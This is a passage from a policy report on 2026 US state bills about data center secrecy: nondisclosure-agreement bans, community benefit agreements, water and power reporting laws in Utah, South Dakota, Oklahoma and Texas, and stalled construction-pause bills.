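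NDAs also help developers bargain over tax breaks. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reported from an industry conference that developers usually approach a town while they are still comparing sites, and that an NDA keeps rival towns from learning which properties they are considering. The Uptime Institute's industry briefing, *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), adds that secrecy can help developers get better subsidies or "play one location off against another." A town that can't see what its rivals are offering may give away more than it needs to.

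Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, admitted in an interview for the Michigan Public story that NDAs feel "sneaky to people," but he gave a less familiar reason for using them. His company is publicly traded, so news of a new campus could affect its share price, and he said an NDA keeps local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. That risk ends once the company announces its plans. State officials in Louisiana signed NDAs for one of its campuses in December 2024, but the state didn't announce the project until May 2026, after a local board had approved the deal.

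Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that companies share more with officials who have signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), and that without them "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen." But West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, got a $10 billion data center without NDAs. Its officials posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and final contract online. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks, but they know what the tax breaks are. The deal shows that Bourgeois was overstating her case, although other developers might not accept the same terms.

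### How common NDAs are

The best-known figure on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) comes from Virginia. University of Mary Washington sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent public records requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. The university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of 31 localities, or 81%, had at least one NDA with a data center company.

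Michigan Public and Wisconsin Watch both describe this as 25 of 31 projects, which is a different claim. In the study, a county with ten projects and one NDA counts once, as does a county whose only project has an NDA. The share of projects with an NDA could therefore be well below 81%. However, the researchers may have missed some agreements. King George County had been "largely unresponsive" to their request at an early stage of the work, according to FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*.

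Wisconsin Watch counted projects and found that officials had signed NDAs for four of the state's seven major data centers, those in Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Kenosha and Janesville. It later found a fifth NDA, for a project in the town of Beloit that was not among the original seven. These numbers are small and cover only very large projects, but together with the Virginia study they suggest that NDAs are not unusual.

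Wisconsin Watch also found secrecy in places without NDAs. In DeForest, a suburb of Madison, village staff were planning with the developer QTS in March 2025, seven months before they told the public about a $12 billion proposal. A ban on NDAs would not have changed this, because it lets officials talk about a project but does not require them to.

### How the bills would work

The table shows the main NDA bills and their last known status as of early December 2026.

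| Bill | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Utah SB 318 | Makes NDAs void and requires officials to publish them | Unclear; no sign that it passed |
| Ohio HB 695 | Makes NDAs void and fines officials up to $1,000 | In a House committee in July; no sign of passage since |
| Michigan SB 1049 | Fines officials up to $1,000 | In a Senate committee in July; no sign of passage since |
| Pennsylvania HB 2359 | Makes a tax exemption depend on not using NDAs | Passed the House 171–31; in a Senate committee in August; no sign of passage since |
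| Delaware SB 312 | Bans NDAs for the largest data centers | Law |
| Florida SB 484 | Allows 12 months of secrecy, then requires disclosure | Law |
| Minnesota HF 4077 | Bans NDAs for projects that use local public money | Defeated in a House committee in April |
| Wisconsin SB 969 | Bans NDAs but protects trade secrets | Failed in March |

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) had some of the toughest terms. The bill would void written and oral nondisclosure agreements about data centers of 20 MW or more, and it would apply to state agencies, cities, counties and anyone acting for them. Officials would have to post any such agreement online within 30 days and keep it there for at least five years, and residents could sue if they didn't.

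Padora's case suggests that publication matters more than voiding the NDA. He already believed that his NDA was unenforceable and still kept quiet, but he could hardly have done so if the county had posted the agreement on its website. The weakness of Utah's bill is that it relies on officials to publish evidence that they broke the law. A resident could sue them, but only after learning that the agreement existed, and an oral agreement might never be discovered.

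Ohio's and Michigan's bills would fine officials who sign secret agreements. A $1,000 fine would be trivial for a company planning a billion-dollar campus, but a township supervisor would have to pay it personally and so would have an easy reason to refuse to sign. Either state's attorney general could sue to collect the fine. Ohio's bill covers only local officials, while Michigan's also covers state officials.

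Ohio's bill would also void the nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The North Dakota memo describes no such clause in Michigan's bill, so a Michigan official who had signed an NDA might owe the state a fine and still worry that the developer would sue over a disclosure. A court might well refuse to enforce an NDA that state law prohibits, but a part-time official is unlikely to want to test that in court.

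In Pennsylvania, Democratic Representative Joe Ciresi tried to put the cost on the developer instead, with a bill that would limit the sales tax exemption for data center equipment to companies that pledge not to use NDAs. The bill would also add reporting duties for projects that claim the exemption. Losing the exemption is a much larger threat than a fine. In *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*, Greg LeRoy (2026), who directs the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, puts the sales tax lost on such projects at 6% to 8% or more of their cost. For a $5 billion campus, that is $300 million to $400 million.

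The bill's penalty for using an NDA depends on the tax exemption, however, so repealing the exemption would also remove the penalty. The Pennsylvania House voted for repeal during budget talks in the summer, but the Senate did not agree. A developer that doesn't need the tax break could also keep using NDAs.

Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator, proposed an outright ban on NDAs between public agencies and data center developers. In August, her bill was still awaiting a vote in a committee she chairs, and there is no sign that it has passed since. That month, Governor Josh Shapiro banned NDAs for data center projects at the agencies he oversees, but his order does not bind the townships and counties that decide on zoning. The order followed Huangpu's reporting on an NDA that Shapiro's economic development secretary had signed with Amazon.

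### Delaware's ban and Florida's year of secrecy

Delaware's bill passed easily, 20–0 in the Senate on June 11 and 37–3 in the House on June 24, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), a tracker of Delaware bills, shows that the governor had signed it by September 16.

Delaware's law, *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that would keep information about large data centers from the public. It sets the size threshold at 100 MW. Of the hypothetical 30 MW, 80 MW and 450 MW projects in the previous section, it would cover only the 450 MW project, whereas Utah's bill would have applied to all three.

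A size threshold is also hard to apply in a law about secrecy, because officials may not know a project's size when they sign an NDA. Beaver Dam's agreement didn't even reveal that the project was a data center. A Delaware official who receives a similar agreement will have to ask what the project is before signing, which is perhaps the law's most useful effect. If the developer refuses to answer, the official has to guess whether the NDA is legal.

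In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted strict transparency rules, which the Senate was willing to pass but the House was not. Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) describes the result, a House rewrite that the Senate accepted at the end of the session. DeSantis signed it and called it "good" even though it did less than he had asked. The law does not ban NDAs with state agencies, and it lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year, after which the public can see the development agreements.

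The important votes can take place within a year. If Florida's 12-month period had applied in Beaver Dam, starting when officials signed the NDA, both council votes would still have happened before the secrecy ended. Pima County's 90-day rule avoids this problem because the 90 days are measured back from the vote.

The same Florida law orders a legislative research office to study the construction and operation of data centers by July 1, 2027. Florida adopted a weak disclosure rule and, like Maryland, ordered a study without pausing construction.

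### Two bipartisan bans that failed

Minnesota's bill also began with support from both parties. Emma Greenman, a Democrat, and Drew Roach, a Republican, sponsored it in the House. Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* lists the bill as HF 4077, while the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* lists it as HF 4007. HF 4077 is probably right, since Women's Press prints it with the bill's full title and uses it again for the later vote. Both articles list the Senate companion as SF 4379.

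At a hearing on March 11, Ashley Grimm, a St. Louis County commissioner, testified that nothing had eroded trust in the county as quickly as NDAs that commissioners had signed with Google. She said the agreements gave the company up to five years to lobby for a data center without the public present. Richard Hilton of Hermantown also testified. A project had been under way there since 2023, but residents learned only in September 2025 that it was a data center. Hilton told the committee that residents weren't asking for "secret engineering plans or designs", but wanted to know about pollution and their wells.

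The committee made two changes before approving the bill without audible dissent. It limited the ban to projects that use local public money or borrowing, after Greenman met with groups representing cities and counties, so a developer that took only state tax breaks might have escaped the ban. The committee also extended the ban to school districts, port authorities and economic development authorities. Cities often leave the early talks to such bodies.

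The bill had failed in the House by April 9. Nine Republicans on the judiciary committee voted it down after the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce and the Minnesota Business Partnership testified. Opponents of such bans generally argue that companies need confidentiality early on and that a ban could expose their trade secrets. Greenman had told lawmakers in March that existing law protects trade secrets and that her bill would not change that law. After the vote, she said the Republicans had "picked the side of the CEOs" and predicted that the bill would pass if the full House could vote on it. The Senate version was still pending in April, but the North Dakota memo lists Minnesota among the states where NDA bills had stalled by July.

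Wisconsin's bill came out of a dispute in Menomonie, where officials signed an NDA in February 2024 with Balloonist, the same shell company as in Beaver Dam. Two months later, the city council changed a land use rule so that "warehousing" included data centers. The city didn't announce the $1.6 billion project until July 2025. Residents objected, the mayor put the project on hold, and the council reversed the rule change in January 2026. Clint Moses, the Republican who represents Menomonie in the state Assembly, then proposed a statewide ban on such NDAs.

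André Jacque, a Republican who led the Senate version, called NDAs "a gag order". The state's data center coalition and its main business lobby opposed the bill, arguing that companies need NDAs in the early stages of a proposal. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) also quotes Jacque as saying that companies could still withhold trade secrets. A Senate committee backed the bill 4–1 on March 13. Ten days later it failed under the session's rules without a floor vote, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 969* (2026). The sponsors had introduced it on February 6, so it may have run out of time.

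### What counts as a trade secret

The broader the definition of a trade secret, the more Wisconsin's exception would have kept hidden. Cooling designs and server layouts are easy to justify keeping secret, because a competitor could copy them and residents have little use for them. Most disputes are about power and water use, tax breaks and the company's name.

In Botetourt County, Virginia, the local water authority approved two agreements in September 2025 to supply a site where Google apparently plans a data center. When a local news outlet asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the amount of water, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Transparency* describes a lawsuit in Oregon to keep a newspaper from seeing how much water Google used to cool a data center, on the grounds that the figures were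 trade secrets. If water use counts as a trade secret, a ban with Wisconsin's exception could still leave residents without those figures.

A competitor might be able to estimate a site's capacity from its power or water use, so the industry's argument has some basis. But a town needs the totals to decide whether its wells and power lines can cope, and it can do that without seeing any of the engineering. AI Now recommends that states declare by law that expected energy and water use, noise, emissions, tax breaks and the names of the companies involved are not trade secrets. A Georgia bill was narrower and targeted only NDAs that hide electricity or water use. That was probably easier to defend than a full ban, but the North Dakota memo lists Georgia among the states where such bills stalled.

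The public approval process doesn't always reveal who will use a proposed data center. TJ Ciccone of Oracle told an industry conference that the process "exposes all of the information" about a project whether or not there is an NDA, Bisnow reported. But in Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed 1.4-million-square-foot data center told supervisors during the zoning process that he was "not at liberty to disclose" who might use it. He said several companies were interested and that developers often settle the zoning before they name a user. In cases like that, residents can't learn the name from the hearing, and a ban on NDAs with officials might not help, because the officials may not know the name either.

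Diorio called a complete ban a "slippery slope" and suggested limiting how long NDAs last or which topics they cover. Florida's law limits how long they last, and Georgia's bill would have limited the topics. A time limit helps residents only if the NDA expires before the vote, and a topic limit helps only if the NDA can't cover water, power and subsidies. A compromise that met both conditions would give residents most of the benefit of a ban and still let a company hide its interest in a site while it buys land.

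Some of the largest companies have since voluntarily given up NDAs with local governments. Microsoft announced its decision in March 2026 in *Putting communities first*. According to GeekWire, the company said it would cancel existing agreements worldwide but would still use NDAs when buying land privately and protect its trade secrets and designs. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice, and OpenAI did so in November.

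These pledges weaken the argument that data centers can't be built without NDAs, since Microsoft evidently thinks it can protect its secrets in other ways. But they are no substitute for a law, because a company can drop a pledge whenever it likes and the pledges do not always cover partners and contractors. Saxena notes that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still involves two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

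### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a binding contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or public works to the community hosting its project. It can also limit what the developer does there. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated one in late 2025 with the developers of an AI data center complex. *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, presents that agreement as a model with some gaps.

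The developers promised the city $20 million, due in installments as each building gets construction financing and starts operating. Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day. All its electricity must come from clean sources, with penalties of $2.5 million to $10 million per building if it doesn't. A letter of credit backs those penalties, meaning a bank must pay if the developer doesn't, so the city would not have to win a lawsuit to collect. The agreement also provides for access to public records.

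Cities need information to negotiate terms like these. A city can't tell whether a cap of 20,000 gallons is strict unless it knows how much water the data center needs, or whether $20 million is generous unless it knows what the developer is getting in return. On LeRoy's figures, $20 million would be about 5% to 7% of the sales tax that a $5 billion campus might avoid. Only 11 of the 36 states with data center subsidy programs publicly name the companies that benefit, according to the federation. These gaps support Simon Wang's remark in March that agreements need to be more transparent.

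Secrecy also delays negotiation past the point when a community has the most bargaining power. Lancaster negotiated after officials had issued zoning opinions and demolition had begun, and the federation blames this delay for the agreement's omissions, including hiring targets, air monitoring and an independent community board. An NDA can cause the same delay. In Beaver Dam, the council had approved the predevelopment agreement and the tax district before residents knew there was anything to negotiate. The federation therefore wants to prohibit NDAs that cover government incentives.

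LeRoy is more skeptical. Good Jobs First helped publish the first manual on community benefit agreements 25 years ago, and he worries that data center companies will use them to make bad deals look good. He wants states to repeal sales tax exemptions, ban NDAs and require 90 days' notice of each project, with an unredacted application that names the end user, before anyone discusses local benefits. He is right that a payment to a local fund doesn't fix a grid or a state budget. But few states are likely to do all of that soon, and a town that must decide on a project this year may get more from an imperfect agreement than from waiting.

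Lawmakers in seven states introduced bills on these agreements, and Nebraska enacted one. Its LB 1010 requires data center owners or operators to sign a community benefit agreement with affected communities, pay the full cost of closing the site, and report annually. The North Dakota memo lists no minimum terms for the agreement. If the law sets none, a developer might satisfy the requirement with a small donation, and a town that knows little about the project would have trouble arguing for more.

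Michigan's HB 6137 and SB 1050 are more specific. Agreements would have to cover local hiring, water use, home efficiency improvements and who pays for new power and water infrastructure, and also benefit other ratepayers. Until the local government signed an agreement, it could not issue site plan approvals or permits, and the state utility commission could not approve a grid connection. Both bills were pending in July, and neither appears to have passed since.

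The federation argues that communities get good terms only if they can credibly refuse a project, and it counts calls for a pause among the ways to do that. Unlike the argument that pauses buy time for study, this one applies even if no pause is enacted, since the threat alone might help a town. Michigan's bills would give local governments similar power over each project, because they could hold up construction by declining to sign an agreement whose terms they didn't like. A hostile town board could therefore delay a project indefinitely.

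## Bills requiring reports on power and water, and notice of new projects

Banning nondisclosure agreements lets officials discuss a data center, but they may not know how much power and water it will use. In 2026, several states passed laws requiring companies to disclose some of this information. Utah and South Dakota now require reports on water use, and Oklahoma requires developers to notify neighbors after buying land. None of the three had paused construction. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised to seek annual reports from every data center and later ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid.

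A reporting law has to specify who reports, how often, to which agency, and how large a data center must be for the requirement to apply. It also has to specify whether the public sees figures for each data center or only totals.

Choosing which quantities to report is difficult. "Water use" can mean all the water a site takes in, or only the part it doesn't return. It can also include the water used by the power plants that supply the site, which Madore notes is typically far more than the site itself uses. An annual electricity total doesn't show peak demand. An 80 MW data center that runs at half power on average uses as much electricity in a year as a 40 MW one that always runs at full power, but the utility needs enough lines and power plants to supply 80 MW.

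### Utah's water law

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Water Transparency Amendments* (2026), or HB 76, applies to data centers that open on or after July 1, 2026, have at least 10,000 square feet of buildings and withdraw at least 75 acre-feet of water a year. An acre-foot is the amount that would cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 325,851 gallons:

75 × 325,851 gallons ÷ 365 days ≈ 67,000 gallons a day

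Utah's reporting threshold is more than three times the daily limit in Lancaster's community benefit agreement. A data center that has not opened has no record of withdrawals, so in practice whether it has to report depends on the developer's own estimate. For Comanche Circle in Hood County, Texas, the 150,000 gallons a day in the water district's minutes would be well above Utah's threshold. The developer's later, much lower figure would be below it if he used no other water. Utah's law is also unclear about whether a one-time fill counts. At Comanche Circle, that fill would take about 290 acre-feet.

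Between 360 and 90 days before construction starts, an operator above the threshold must tell the local water provider how much water it expects to consume and give the state's Division of Water Rights an estimate of its annual withdrawals. The estimate must come with any plans to treat discharges, adjust their temperature or reuse water. Once the data center is open, the operator must report each year's actual withdrawals by the following July 1.

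The division must then publish the withdrawal figures for each data center, "not in the aggregate," by September 1. Operators can ask it to keep most of the rest confidential, including how they treat discharges and save water. The division may release those details only anonymously and combined by county, though it is unclear how several companies' wastewater treatment plans could be combined.

Engineering News-Record reported in March that the state would publish the water data only in aggregate. But the version of the bill that went to a House committee on January 22 already required separate figures for each data center, so the magazine may have confused those figures with the confidential details.

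That January version, also on the Utah Legislature's website, was stricter than the final law in other ways. It covered existing data centers as well as new ones, regardless of how much water they used. Operators would have had to report how much water they discharged and compare each year's actual use with their projections. Those who failed to report would have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day. The Water Report's *New Law Mandates Utah Data Center Water Reporting* describes a compromise that followed talks with data center operators.

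The maximum fine is now $100 a day, so a company that doesn't disclose its water use would pay at most $36,500 a year unless the state took it to court. The final law also dropped the annual comparison, which would have shown which developers' estimates were reliable. Residents can still compare the published figures, but they will have to wait several years for them.

An exception could weaken the annual reports. A data center doesn't have to file them if the state engineer already requires water data from it under another law, even if those data are less complete. The duty to publish covers only what operators report under HB 76, not data they file under other laws.

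The Utah House passed an earlier version of the weaker bill 72–0, but the Senate rejected the revised version 13–15 on March 5, according to the Legislature's voting record. Senators reconsidered about an hour later and passed it 19–5. The governor signed it on March 23.

Breathe Utah, an air quality group, expected the law to have only a small effect on water use because it sets no limit. Its *HB 076 Data Center Water Policy Amendments* argues that the reports would help local governments and water providers judge whether they can serve a proposed data center. Richardson reports in *New bill forces Utah data center to disclose water use estimates* that conservationists want the state to do more.

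### Utah's energy bill and the trouble with totals

Utah state representative Rosalba Dominguez proposed similar reports on electricity in HB 585, *Data Center Amendments* (2026). The bill covered data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more. It would have required operators to tell their utility, at least 90 days before construction, the expected peak demand, annual consumption and source of power, including any fuel they planned to burn on site. Operators would also have had to report the actual figures every March.

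The utility would have passed only totals and averages to the state's Public Service Commission, which would have reported them to a legislative committee. The bill's summary lists "enforcement mechanisms", but the text contains none. In *HB 585 Data Center Amendments*, Breathe Utah supported the bill as a way to inform future policy and listed its final status as "Not Considered".

If one Utah utility had served the hypothetical 30 MW, 80 MW and 450 MW data centers from earlier, all running at full power, it would have reported a combined peak of 560 MW and average consumption of about 1.6 million megawatt-hours a year per site. A 187 MW data center would use that much, but none of the three is close to that size. Residents near the 30 MW site could easily have concluded that it was six times its actual size.

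The total is useful to a state planning new power plants, so Dominguez's bill would have served the legislature reasonably well. It would have been little help to a town.

### Oklahoma's notice to neighbors

Oklahoma's HB 2992 is mainly about who pays for electricity, but it also requires notice of land purchases. It took effect on July 1, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026).

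The Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026) describes a notice requirement for anyone who buys land for a new data center that will add 75 MW or more. Within 60 days of the purchase, the buyer must notify the commission, the county commissioners and the owners of abutting land by certified mail. The requirement also covers anyone acting for the data center, so a developer cannot avoid it by using a shell company. It does not apply inside a municipality or an industrial park, and the law exempts companies that build generation for their own use. The commission's summary does not mention any requirement to include power or water estimates in the notice.

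The state Senate's version had required a public meeting and notice to every property owner within five miles at least 60 days before the purchase, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma lawmakers to make final changes to data center customer protection bill* (2026). A committee of both chambers replaced this with notice to abutting owners after the purchase. The committee's draft included fines of $1,500 a day, 15 times Utah's maximum.

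In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Boles, Green Applaud Governor for Signing Bill Protecting Consumers* (2026), one of the sponsors said the law would prevent deals "behind closed doors without input from local property owners". The Senate's version might have prevented such deals, but under the final law neighbors get a letter after the land deal has closed.

Waiting until the developer has bought the land is reasonable, since the news can then no longer raise the price the developer pays. A letter sent two months later may still arrive well before the county votes on the project. But a developer who holds only an option has not yet bought the land, and could probably get the county's approval before completing the purchase. The commission also defines a large data center by its contract with an electricity supplier, which a developer may not have signed when it buys the land.

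### South Dakota's water reports

South Dakota's governor signed SB 135, the *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens*, on March 24. The law applies to sites with a peak demand of 10 MW or more. It also protects local governments' power to regulate data centers.

Before such a site starts operating, its operator must tell each local water provider how much water it expects to use. Each provider then decides in writing whether the local supply can support that amount. If they all agree it can, the state's Board of Water Management tells the public that the operator has met the requirement, but doesn't have to disclose the projected amount. After that, the operator reports average water use to the board twice a year, and the board must publish the figures.

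South Dakota's law has an advantage over Utah's because it requires someone who knows the local water supply to judge the estimate. But a company could finish an expensive building before the water provider receives the notice, and a small water district might then find it hard to object. The law doesn't specify what happens if a provider objects, though the board can limit how much water a data center uses.

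The South Dakota law makes water use figures public but does not require operators to publish their power use. House Bill 1301, the failed pause bill, would have required publication of peak demand but not water use.

### Laws elsewhere

Nebraska's LB 1010 also requires annual reports. Tennessee instead requires a utility, before it raises rates, to make and publish a written finding that data centers did not cause the increase, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council. The finding won't show residents how much power a particular site uses, but it addresses whether the data center is raising their bills, which is what many of them most want to know.

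Bills that would require more detailed reports have often failed. Madore lists two from 2025 that did not pass, a New Jersey bill on water use and waste heat and the Virginia bill on quarterly reports. A 2026 proposal in Illinois would cover the water that power plants use to generate electricity for data centers. The Utah and South Dakota laws cover that water only if the plant is part of the data center site.

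### Texas collects the figures but can't easily publish them

Abbott made his pledge on June 10, 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) lists annual reporting of electricity and water use by all data centers among his priorities for the 2027 legislative session. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) describes the aim as accurate data "necessary for state planning". It contains no commitment to make the reports public.

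The Texas Public Utility Commission surveyed data center companies about their water use, cooling systems and electricity demand. Legislators learned that fewer than a third had responded, according to Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*. The 28 companies that replied represented 92 facilities, some still in development. Brad Buckley, a Republican state representative, said that bad data would produce a bad study.

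Martin (2026) reported in September, in *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*, that state planners first had to work out how to reach the operators. In July, the commission and the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had recommended a law requiring data centers to register with them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026).

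On August 3, Abbott ordered the two bodies to audit every data center seeking a connection to ERCOT's grid, without waiting for the legislature to act. Projects that don't comply with the audit can't connect. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project must supply, including its expected annual and peak use of power and water, its cooling technology, its tax breaks and who controls it.

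The order also barred all data center projects from moving forward until the audit was complete. Taken literally, this was a statewide pause on new grid connections, though the governor had not called it one. The ban gave developers a much stronger reason to answer than the survey had.

ERCOT expected to finish its data center audit by December and thought it could cover more than 400 large and medium-sized electricity users (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). It published its questions about effects on communities on September 18 (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). ERCOT has asked developers for permission to publish their answers (KWBU, 2026, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*). By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let it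 publish their water use, electricity demand and noise levels (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*).

That is less than 1.5% of the projects. The state could demand the figures from developers, but the governor's order did not require anyone to publish them. A registration law would have the same gap unless legislators also required publication, as Utah did for water. For now, what Texans can find out about a project depends on whether it needs tax breaks or rezoning and where it gets its power and water, as Méndez, Goldenstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where to find information about data centers in Texas*.

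### One project under each state's rules

Suppose a developer plans an 80 MW data center on county land just outside a town. The data center will take its power from the grid and withdraw 100 acre-feet of water a year, about 89,000 gallons a day. The developer buys the land on January 15, 2027, and the county approves the project on October 1. Construction starts on June 1, 2028, and the data center opens in January 2030.

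The table shows what a resident could learn under each state's rules.

| Rule | What a resident could learn | When | Before the county's vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma HB 2992 | That someone has bought the land for a large data center, if the resident owns abutting land | By March 16, 2027 | Yes |
| Utah HB 76 | Expected withdrawals, then actual withdrawals each year | Operator files the estimate between June 7, 2027, and March 3, 2028; state publishes it by September 1 of the next year | Probably not |
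| Utah HB 585 (not passed) | Combined power use of the utility's large data centers | After construction starts | No |
| South Dakota SB 135 | That water providers accept the projected use, then average actual use | Any time before the opening, then twice a year | Probably not |
| Texas pledge | Annual power and water use, if the legislature requires publication | Probably after the opening | No |

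Only Oklahoma's rule guarantees any information before the vote, and the letter it requires goes only to the neighbors and a few officials. Residents who live farther away might hear about the project from them, but the letter might not include any figures.

In Utah, the developer could wait until March 2028 to file its estimate, five months after the county's approval. Even if it filed as early as possible, in June 2027, the state would have until September 2028 to put the figure online. A resident who knew about the estimate could probably get it sooner with a records request, because it is not among the details that operators can keep confidential. The county must notify the water provider before approving the project, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions. But figures for the first full year of actual withdrawals would not have to appear until September 2031, almost four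 years after the county's approval.

Hood County's new rule would work better for this purpose, because it requires water and energy details in the concept plan that commissioners vote on. A state could do the same by requiring developers to file their estimates with the zoning application. Some developers don't know at that stage who will use the building or how they will cool it, so their estimates would be rough. They could still give an upper limit, which is the figure a town needs to compare with its water supply.

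### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies may object to reporting laws on three grounds. The weakest is probably the cost of compliance. Utah's annual report must state actual withdrawals and briefly describe efforts to save water and prevent pollution. A large operator should already have most of this information, and the law exempts sites that use little water. But a company with data centers in both Utah and South Dakota must follow two schedules, with different thresholds and measures of water use, which is a good reason for states to agree on a common form.

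Security is a better reason to withhold some details. A saboteur could use a plan showing a site's substations or backup fuel tanks, but would learn very little from its annual water use. Security can also be a reason to require disclosure, at least to the state. Texas regulators want to extend a law against foreign threats to the grid to cover large data centers, and Abbott's audit includes who owns each project.

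Protecting trade secrets is the usual reason for publishing only totals, but totals can hide a site's figures from competitors only if the utility serves at least three sites. If it serves one large data center, the total is that site's figure. If it serves two, each operator can subtract its own use from the total to learn its competitor's. With three or more, residents can't work out the figures for their own town either.

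A county total for data center water withdrawals doesn't show how much comes from any one town. If the total is 500 acre-feet a year, a town's share could be 20, which its water system might handle easily, or 400, which it might not. Utah's law avoids this problem for withdrawals, but it lets operators keep the details of their discharges confidential. A town downstream of a data center may therefore learn how much water the site takes in but not the condition of the water it releases.

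## Why most state pause bills stalled

By mid-March 2026, none of the 14 pause bills that MultiState was tracking in 11 states had passed its first chamber, and most never did. Legislators voted some down in committee and left others there until the session ended, even though a March poll found that about seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data center in their area.

### How the bills died

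Three of the bills lost committee votes on the same day, February 18. In South Dakota, a motion to recommend Senate Bill 232 failed 3–5 in the Senate State Affairs Committee, according to FastDemocracy. KOTA Radio reported that senators then tied 4–4 on a motion to kill the bill, argued about whether they could vote again, and finally tabled it 5–3. A committee also voted 10–2 to defer House Bill 1301, which paired a pause with annual reports, to the 41st legislative day, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1301* (2026). South Dakota legislators kill bills this way because the session ends before then.

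In New Hampshire, a House committee voted 15–0 against the one-year pause, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1265* (2026). The full House killed it by voice vote on March 11. Public testimony had favored the pause, with 142 submissions in support and 10 against, according to NH Cornerstone's *HB1265* (2026), though people who write to a committee are not a representative sample of the state.

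Most of the other bills never got a vote:

- **Maryland:** House Bill 120 had a hearing on February 3 and stayed in committee, according to the Data Center Alliance of Maryland's *End of Session Data Center Policy Review* (2026).
- **Wisconsin:** The Assembly bill lapsed on March 23 under the session's rules, like the state's NDA bill. BillTrack50 (2026) lists eight sponsors, all Democrats.
- **Georgia:** House Bill 1059 died in the Georgia General Assembly on April 2 without leaving the House, and the shorter pause in House Bill 1012 did not pass either. Newsday reported that lawmakers "never seriously considered" a moratorium.
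- **Oklahoma:** Senate Bill 1488 went to a committee on February 3 and was still there when the session's end killed it in May, according to BillTrack50's *SB1488* (2026).
- **Minnesota:** The House version went to a committee on April 9. After that it gained five more sponsors but made no progress, as the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4888* (2026) shows. Jen McEwen, the Democrat who sponsored the Senate version, said that her requests for a hearing had been denied, according to Thompson and Richesin (2026), in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026*. Lawmakers went home in May.

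Virginia's bill is still pending because a House committee carried it over to the 2027 session by voice vote on February 6, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026). Vermont and South Carolina had not passed their bills by July, when the North Dakota Legislative Council wrote that New York would be the first state to enact a pause if its governor signed one. The Vermont and South Carolina legislatures were in the last year of a two-year term, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Michigan's legislature is in session until the end of December, but there is no sign that its bills have advanced.

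Party control explains some of these failures. At least six of the 13 bills compared earlier had a lead sponsor from the chamber's minority party: both Georgia bills, the South Dakota House bill, and the bills in Maryland, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. But belonging to the majority did not help much. Republicans' bills also failed in Oklahoma and South Dakota, where Republicans control the legislatures, and a Democrat's bill failed in Virginia's Democratic House.

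Support for pauses crossed party lines. In *Costs, local backlashes cause GOP state legislators to cool*, Larreal named six states where Republicans had led or backed pause bills. South Dakota and Michigan bring the total to eight. Kendal Sacchieri, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told Larreal that she did not understand her own party. She said Republicans usually object when subsidized wind and solar projects take up farmland, and asked why they were "OK with these" data centers.

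### The case against a pause

Maryland's bill shows that a pause can draw opposition from many different groups. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists 19 entries opposed, five in favor, including the lead sponsor, and three in favor with amendments. The opponents included the Data Center Coalition, two chambers of commerce, several building trades unions and the league that represents Maryland's towns. Food & Water Watch and environmental groups such as Waterkeepers Chesapeake also opposed this version of the bill, which included a gas or nuclear requirement.

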